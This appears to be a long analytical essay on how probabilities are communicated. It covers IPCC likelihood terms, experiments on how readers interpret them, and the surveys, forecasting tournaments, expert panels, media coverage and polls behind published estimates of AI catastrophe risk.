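| Term | Official table | Range beside the word | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% | 10% |
| Average | 27% | 40% | 22% |

The combined format adds only a few characters, but it roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms, and the pattern of improvement was similar across all the samples. Still, 60% of readings fell outside a range that participants had in front of them, rising to 68% for "very unlikely". With only the table, people did little better than chance on "likely" and "unlikely".

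Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%, so they tended to err in the same direction.

Inattention could explain some of this pull towards the middle. If four out of five readers take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and an inattentive fifth answers 50%, the average is 14% even though 80% of the readings are correct. But the actual share of correct readings was only 16%.

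Participants may also have reported what they believed about the climate instead of what they thought the authors meant. Wintle and colleagues got much better results with sentences from intelligence reports: 82% of best estimates fell inside a range printed in brackets. That could be because readers had weaker opinions on those topics, or because the American intelligence ranges are less extreme than the IPCC's.

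### Fitting the ranges to the readers

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried changing the scale to match how readers understood its terms. They started from the figures that American participants in the international study gave for each term on its own, and set each boundary where one term became a better description than the next. They then checked the new ranges against British and Australian readings of the panel's sentences.

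| Term | IPCC range | Range based on readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% |

The new ranges matched 50% of the British participants' interpretations and 45% of the Australians'. The IPCC's ranges matched 27% and 25%, even though these participants could look at the IPCC's table and had never seen the new one. Random answers would match the new scale 25% of the time and the IPCC's 22%, so wider ranges alone don't explain the new scale's better results.

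But under the new scale, an event with a 45% chance would count as "likely", which few scientists would accept. "Very unlikely" would also include chances as high as 15%, making the scale less useful for rare disasters. Printing a number beside the word helps readers while keeping the distinctions writers need.

### Beliefs, severity and translation

In the 2012 American study, people's interpretations of likelihood words varied with their political ideology and their views about climate change. The combined format helped regardless of either, so it is useful even for an audience whose members disagree about the danger.

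A 2003 study by Patt and Schrag, described by Budescu and colleagues, found that writers and readers interpret likelihood words differently and that the interpretations vary with the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag suspected that this leads the public to underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. One possible reason is that people who are used to hearing serious dangers exaggerated mentally lower the odds when someone says a storm will "probably" flood the town. IPCC authors use the same scale for mild and severe outcomes, so a reader who discounts their words will underestimate the probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues mention the effect of severity in their guidance but don't say what authors should do about it. The effect could matter a great deal for warnings of extinction, the most severe outcome.

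Translation adds another source of error, because the nearest equivalent of "unlikely" in another language may suggest a different probability. The 2014 study found that readers of different languages interpreted the terms more similarly when the probability range appeared beside the word, which is useful for a panel that works mostly in English. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written by a steering committee for two workshops, says that only the summaries, frequently asked questions and glossary are translated into the other official UN languages, and that translations of the sixth assessment are still incomplete.

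### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"

Warnings about AI catastrophe mostly need terms for low probabilities. These terms differ in whether they direct attention to the event happening or to it not happening, a property that psychologists call *directionality* and that the numerical scale doesn't capture. People who complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …" usually choose a reason why it will stay dry. If the sentence begins "There is a small possibility", they usually choose a reason why it could flood.

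Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied the effects in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents each saw one of the two phrases. They gave the probability it expressed as a number, completed a sentence about a flood, and judged whether a scientist who used it in a televised discussion to describe the likelihood of a 3°C rise agreed with the other scientists. They also looked at a chart of 200 model results for sea-level rise, ranging from 50 to 90 cm, and picked a rise that fitted the phrase.

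| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason against the flood | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | 48% | 22% |
| Picked a sea-level rise outside the models' range | 60% | 11% |

Participants gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability, yet they were much more inclined to think of the event not happening and to think that scientists disagreed. Misreading the chart doesn't explain why they chose extreme values, because the 86% who correctly stated how many models showed particular rises chose extreme values as often as the rest.

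A larger experiment, with 802 people, attributed the forecast to the IPCC and included a version with numbers. All four statements were about whether global warming would reach 3°C.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Average concern (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.6 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.7 |
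| "10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.8 |
| "Likely" *not* to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.7 |

The number had much the same effect as "a small probability". This complicates the combined format, because "unlikely (10–33%)" pairs a word that directs attention away from the event with a number that directs attention towards it. The experiment didn't include that combination. "A small probability (10–33%)" would avoid the conflict.

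The differences in concern were not statistically significant, so getting readers to think about an outcome didn't noticeably increase their worry, though it may still affect what they do. Juanchich and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, a computer game in which people were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". This complicates Budescu's result, because readers of "unlikely" may give too high a number when asked for one and still behave as if the event won't happen.

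The result about scientific agreement is harder to interpret, because people who expect warming to pass 3°C may doubt that many scientists would call this "unlikely". Their answers would then reflect their own disagreement with the forecast. An experiment with 873 people supports this explanation. It used two forecasts of whether UK warming would exceed a given level, 2.3°C if emissions are low and 4.1°C on current trends. Participants generally expected more warming than the low-emissions forecast. "Unlikely" reduced the scientific agreement they perceived for that forecast but made no significant difference for the other.

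People who don't expect an AI catastrophe may respond more like readers of the 4.1°C forecast. If so, the choice between "unlikely" and "a small probability" would barely change how much agreement they see among AI experts, though it could affect whether they think about the catastrophe happening.

Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases, such as "a low probability of severe drought", partly because they make scientists sound more united. That is a benefit if the scientists do agree, but AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so the same impression would be misleading. "A small probability" is still the better choice for a warning because it draws attention to the possible outcome. The writer should state the disagreement separately.

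### Has the panel changed its practice?

Michael Smithson, a co-author of the 2014 study, wrote in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) that the panel had amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 experiment. But the 2010 guidance doesn't cite that study or adopt its main proposal, which was to print a range beside every term. It says that authors with enough information should preferably give a distribution or a range, such as 90–95%, *instead of* the term.

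Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the panel gave its official ranges in a footnote to its summaries for policymakers and in a box in the technical report. Budescu told the magazine that the panel was trying sensible things but was "slow in adjusting". At the Oslo meeting two years later, he asked the panel to print the range every time it used a likelihood term, to redraw the ranges so that they matched everyday usage and didn't overlap, and to let authors narrow a range when the evidence allowed.

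The panel has a reasonable argument for keeping the official ranges unchanged. If "very likely" started at 75% instead of 90%, a finding could go from "likely" in one report to "very likely" in the next without any new evidence. But printing the existing ranges would not cause this problem.

The framework was still the 2010 version when Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* examined three later special reports. Critics had complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The 2021 report on physical science did introduce the wording "low likelihood", using it 115 times and "unlikely" 99 times. The new wording doesn't solve the problem of directionality. When Juanchich and colleagues tested "the likelihood is low", 86% of participants chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen.

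The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the seventh assessment's physical science report for 10 August to 2 October. The background material for the February workshops still cites the 2010 guidance as the basis for confidence statements, and the panel doesn't appear to have published a replacement. Its general procedures are due for review, and it could reconsider the guidance then.

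### Borrowing the scale for AI

The *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms, arguing that climate scientists have already tested and refined them over thirty years of public controversy. The strongest objection it considers is that AI researchers sometimes need to distinguish probabilities more extreme than the scale allows. It suggests that numbers become more important in those cases. A reviewer of the post would put a number or range in brackets after every term, a practice that Budescu's experiments support.

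Climate scientists have much more evidence for their likelihood statements than AI researchers do. The sixth assessment drew on about 60,000 references, and 664 authors and review editors are working on the seventh. Research groups run different climate models on the same emissions scenarios, so authors can see how many models produce a given outcome. Experts and governments sent 32,000 comments on the last report about reducing emissions, and authors have to respond to each one. The panel's 195 member governments also approve each summary line by line. Delegates sometimes use the likelihood and confidence terms as diplomatic tools in these negotiations, but governments have accepted the wording before they have to act on it.

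AI researchers have no shared model of how a catastrophe would happen, but they do have surveys and forecasts. The IPCC guidance allows a likelihood to be based on experts' views. However, it also says that confidence should be high or very high, which is hard to achieve when the experts' estimates differ so much.

An author team that followed the 2010 rules therefore probably couldn't call human extinction from AI either "likely" or "unlikely". It would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" without giving a likelihood, and an official would learn as little about the odds from that as from Kent's "possible". But someone who uses the likelihood terms without following the rules makes a personal estimate look like a panel's finding.

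The IPCC guidance encourages authors to report severe outcomes with low probabilities, in words if they can't give numbers, and to judge causes and effects separately. A panel on AI could rate the evidence separately for dangerous capability, harmful behaviour and the failure of safeguards. Officials would then know where the evidence was weakest and could fund research there, even without an overall probability.

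## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are produced and checked

An IPCC author team has to rate its evidence before stating a likelihood, but anyone can announce a 10% chance of AI catastrophe without doing so. Most published estimates come from individuals giving a personal view, surveys of AI researchers, a 2022 forecasting tournament, and a panel that has answered questions about AI since June 2025. Some people spent months on their estimates while others answered an interviewer on the spot, and they were often estimating different things.

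### Personal estimates

The public usually sees a p(doom) as a bare percentage. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10–25%. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His comparison gives no probability for either danger, so it helps only people who already have a figure for nuclear war.

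In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10–20% and told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Scribner reports this estimate without a forecast period or condition, unlike Hinton's older 10% figure in IMD's FAQ, so readers can't tell whether Hinton has become more worried.

Adding the word "could" can change which event a probability refers to. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) applies Hubinger's figure to AI being able to kill all humans, while Tang applied it to AI actually doing so. A person might think there is a 50% chance that AI will become able to kill everyone and a 10% chance that it will do so.

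A Simon Fraser University web page, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, groups people who give such figures by their reasoning, from those who think outside controls on AI will be enough to those who think nobody can solve the problem. It also marks people who build or fund AI systems. This is more informative than a ranking by percentage, because two people may both say 20% for very different reasons. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can even be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, which makes it closer to a confidence level than to a likelihood.

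### What researchers say when someone asks them

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied. Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
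|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second version describes one way the first could come true, so its probability can't be higher. Yet its median answer was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The jump may also exaggerate how much the answers differed, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51% of a group answer 5% or less and the rest answer 10% or more, only a couple of people in every hundred need to change their answers to move the median from 5% to 10%.

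The 100-year limit, by contrast, did not change the median. Perhaps respondents think any such disaster would come within a century, or paid little attention to the limit.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction in this way. Only 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and many people have wondered whether worried researchers were more likely to do so. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%.

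This last point is a good defence against the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered the subject give much the same answer as people who have studied it, the 5% may owe little to expertise. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although other forecasts changed. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which researchers gave even odds to "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that outdoes people at every task, moved from 2060 to 2047. The unchanged 5% could reflect a settled judgment, or it could be what people write when they mean "small, but not nothing".

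The mean answer to the first version was 16.2%, higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Who is asked affects the result even more than the choice between mean and median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a close variant of the same question, collected from an audience at Harvard before the event began. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had improved for more than two years between the surveys.

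A later survey by a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation, and treats this as a corrective to media hype. But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here, so these results don't contradict the earlier survey.

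Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This preference can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe, because one researcher might want a slowdown at a 1% risk while another might accept a 10% risk for the sake of new medicines.

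AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as forthcoming. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) therefore still used the 2023 answers for comparison. It asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first version of the question. The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the researchers'.

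Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes many people saying 10%, so this agreement should not be counted as 241 expert opinions. If one newspaper prints a figure and 240 others copy it, the figure is no more likely to be right.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to find out whether argument would bring people with opposing views closer together. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people more accurate.

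Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of disaster. This is only weak evidence that the lower probabilities are more accurate, because predicting other people's forecasts well doesn't require knowing what will happen.

The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the tournament's full report adds the figures for AI.

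| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual answers varied far more, by many orders of magnitude even among superforecasters.

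Four months of discussion barely narrowed the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that people who weighed each other's evidence as probability theory recommends should have moved closer together. They suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because no one would be embarrassed by a wrong forecast about 2100. In support, they note that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These people also overestimated how high others' long-range figures were.

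There are also more mundane explanations. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant doubted that written threads were adequate and had wanted calls instead. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for replies.

The same comments give reasons to doubt that the "experts" represent specialists in general. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the median for specialists who were willing to spend a summer debating human extinction, and it is not known what the experts who declined would have said.

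### One in thirty million

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave odds instead, filling in the X in "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

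| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Here, two ways of asking for a number gave answers that differed by a factor of more than half a million. By comparison, readings of "serious possibility" in the 1951 Yugoslav estimate ranged from 20% to 80%, a factor of four.

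Neither answer clearly reflects what the graduates believed. People tend to enter whole numbers from 1 to 99 in a percentage box, and even 1% is high for an extinction risk. The odds version may have biased answers downward just as much, because people mostly remember the extreme examples from such a list. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. One commenter proposed testing this by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others a list of odds for ordinary events, such as rolling a five.

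AI Impacts doubts that its own results have this problem. It argues that a researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or more, which is hard to explain as rounding from a tiny number. This counts against the idea that researchers were rounding, but it doesn't show that they would have kept to 5% after reading about lightning. The graduates had also seemed to mean their 5%. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who knew the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change estimates by a factor of a hundred.

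### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
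| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% a score of 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups were badly wrong, the superforecasters slightly more so. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts on AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. Multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to one, but this overstates the evidence. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

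The experts might also have forecast AI better because they tend to expect technology to advance quickly. Their median forecast for the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

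Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk, so this record can't show whose estimates of extinction risk are better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of AI's scores on research-related tests was mostly right. Three quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to match people at every task would lead to something like extinction. Their fears evidently hadn't kept them from forecasting the near future well. But this doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk are accurate, because predicting how well a model will code next year requires different knowledge from predicting whether people will lose control of its successors.

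The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### A panel that keeps answering

The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. That is much longer than most people spend on estimating p(doom), but still a short time to consider questions about humanity's future.

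In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

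| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Read as one person's forecast, the bottom row implies a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that, so the experts seem to think the dangerous time comes early. (Medians of a group needn't fit together like one person's beliefs, so this is only a rough reading.)

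The difference between 2% and 10% also doesn't measure how much a law that slowed AI down would cut the risk. Progress could be slow because of a treaty or because researchers got stuck. Those two worlds may differ in many ways, and the panel's question doesn't distinguish between them.

Combining the two rows into one overall probability requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two scenarios, somebody who thought rapid progress had a 25% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 4%, and somebody who thought it had a 75% chance would put it at 8%. An earlier round of the panel does not supply this estimate. The average expert in that round predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as an ordinary probability, but restored the original wording after a reader objected,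 as a comment thread on *Introducing LEAP* records. The reader was right, because a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will and a 77% chance that nobody will.

Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Their median estimate for the rapid scenario was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed two thirds of the total risk to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it will be involved in every other kind of catastrophe. The Doomsday Clock's board also faces this difficulty in separating AI's risk from other risks.

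The probabilities were much higher for a much smaller event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. So superforecasters don't always give lower figures than experts on AI, and the gap in the tournament may have had more to do with extinction in particular.

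The strict rules of the panel's questions can matter more than the forecasts. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

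### Numbers that can't be lined up

A journalist could quote any of the figures below as expert opinion on AI catastrophe. The last comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025.

| Figure | Event | Forecast period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | None |
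| 3%, tournament experts | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None |
| 10%, panel experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
| Over 10% for each of 18 risks, 272 experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Business as usual |

The panel and the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave probabilities for different events, and neither event includes the other. An AI system that took permanent control without killing anyone would count only for AI Impacts. The panel's event, but not the survey's, would include an AI-designed virus that killed a billion people if the rest of humanity recovered. Either probability could therefore be the higher one without contradiction, and we can't conclude from the panel's doubled figure that it is twice as worried as the researchers.

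Sources define "catastrophic" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves it for harm to about a tenth of humanity. In the study of 272 experts, a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The panel would call the same attack a "major harm event" and cover it in a different question.

Readers can check probabilities for consistency when the same people judge two events and one event includes the other. The tournament experts' forecasts pass this check because their 3% for extinction by AI is no higher than their 6% for extinction from any cause, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

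### Why a good record would take centuries

Suppose a forecaster gives each of *n* independent events a 5% chance and none of them happens. If 5% is the right rate, the probability of this result is 0.95ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate if, under it, a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have less than a 5% chance. That chance is 5.1% for 58 events and 4.8% for 59, so it takes 59 non-events in a row to reject a rate of 5%.

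| Stated probability | Independent non-events needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even these numbers overstate the test's power. If the true rate were 2% and a forecaster kept saying 5%, there would be only about a 30% chance that none of 59 events happened. Otherwise, at least one would happen and the test would miss the error.

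An AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single event, and splitting the century into shorter periods doesn't make a forecast of it much easier to check. Rejecting a constant risk of 10% a decade, roughly Hubinger's figure carried forward, would take 29 decades without a catastrophe.

Researchers could try to reach the required number by adding other questions about rare events, but the questions would have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If the outcomes have an average correlation of *r*, *n* questions provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 59 questions provide less information than nine independent ones.

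The test is also lopsided. A single catastrophe would be strong evidence against a forecaster who had said 0.1%. Most people would survive the event in the panel's question, so someone could score the forecasts afterwards, unlike after extinction.

Forecasts about smaller disasters can be checked sooner. The 272 experts judged that 18 risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and that the other six each have more than a 5% chance. Together, these estimates imply an expected total of more than 2.1 such outcomes, whether or not the risks are independent. If none has occurred by the end of 2030, that would count against these estimates, though the experts could say that the risks were correlated or that governments didn't carry on as usual. People may also disagree about whether AI caused a given loss, especially for listed risks such as rising inequality, which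 is harder to attribute than a cyberattack.

### Is a guess better than nothing?

AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' forecasts are probably unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, the survey disproved a claim people used to make, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Second, governments have to decide whether to rush or restrain the technology, and their decisions assume some view of the danger whether they state it or not.

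The first reason is convincing, but it requires only that percentages be honest, not that they be accurate. The second shows that officials can't avoid guessing, but not that a survey median will improve their guesses. Karger and colleagues, who favour forecasting tournaments, acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. An official who treats a 5% estimate as a measurement could be worse off than one who admits to having no idea.

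A better defence of numbers is that they make disagreements visible, so people can look for the cause and argue about that. In the panel's ninth round, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before 10% of humanity died.

People can learn before 2100 whether governments react to warnings about AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if governments react and 10% if they don't, and thinks the two equally likely, for an overall risk of 6%. An AI failure then kills several hundred people, and governments respond with strict controls. If that response is four times as likely when governments heed warnings as when they don't, the forecaster should now be 80% sure that they do, and the overall risk falls to 3.6%. If governments had not responded,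 the estimate would have risen. Someone who had said only "p(doom) is 6%" would have no particular reason to revise that estimate in either direction.

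## How the public reads a stated probability of AI catastrophe

Estimates like these reached a mass audience in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees tend to be the most concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

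### Three posts and their retelling

| | Outcome | Deadline | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | "Next few years" | "Could" |

Only Hubinger gave a probability, and it was for an outcome by 2036. Reporters soon conflated the researchers' posts. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans this decade. Williamson's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (2026) instead lengthened Coxon's deadline from four years to ten. PBS reported a belief that AI could "threaten human life", which could mean anything from a single death to human extinction.

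If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years implies about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Someone who combined the 10% with that earlier deadline would more than double the risk, because 10% by the end of 2030 implies about 22% over ten years.

Coxon's post had over 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Similar warnings had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Two differences were that Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and that many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades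 can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is no evidence for or against Hubinger's estimate.

### An estimate or a safety alarm?

Axios observed that researchers were stating a probability of catastrophe as shorthand for their uncertainty, but people outside the labs were hearing it as a safety warning. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

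The comparison is unfair in one respect, because airlines know their accident rate from millions of flights, while Hubinger's figure is a judgment about something that has never happened. But uncertainty doesn't make a risk of this size acceptable. If an engineer says the chance of a crash is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is still 10%, and a sensible passenger would still refuse to fly. People who found Hubinger's estimate alarming had understood it correctly. They would have been mistaken only if they took it for a measurement, or for a figure that all AI researchers accept.

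Some readers took the posts as more than a warning. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated them as a company's admission that it was building a weapon it probably couldn't control. An estimate of the chance of an accident isn't a threat. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he was angry that people who believe they can were still building them. A probability from someone who works on the danger also raises the question of why that person carries on, which Hubinger's short post barely answered.

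Others suspected marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so marketing is an unlikely motive in his case, though it may have motivated people who stayed.

### What the polls can show

A few days later, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". About half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

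"Moderate" is an estimative word without a range, so one respondent could have meant 5% and another 40%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) counts people who gave this answer as terrified. Without them there is no majority, and someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern doesn't translate into a probability. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* complained that people answering a similar YouGov poll question may be responding to how likely they think extinction is or to how bad it would be.

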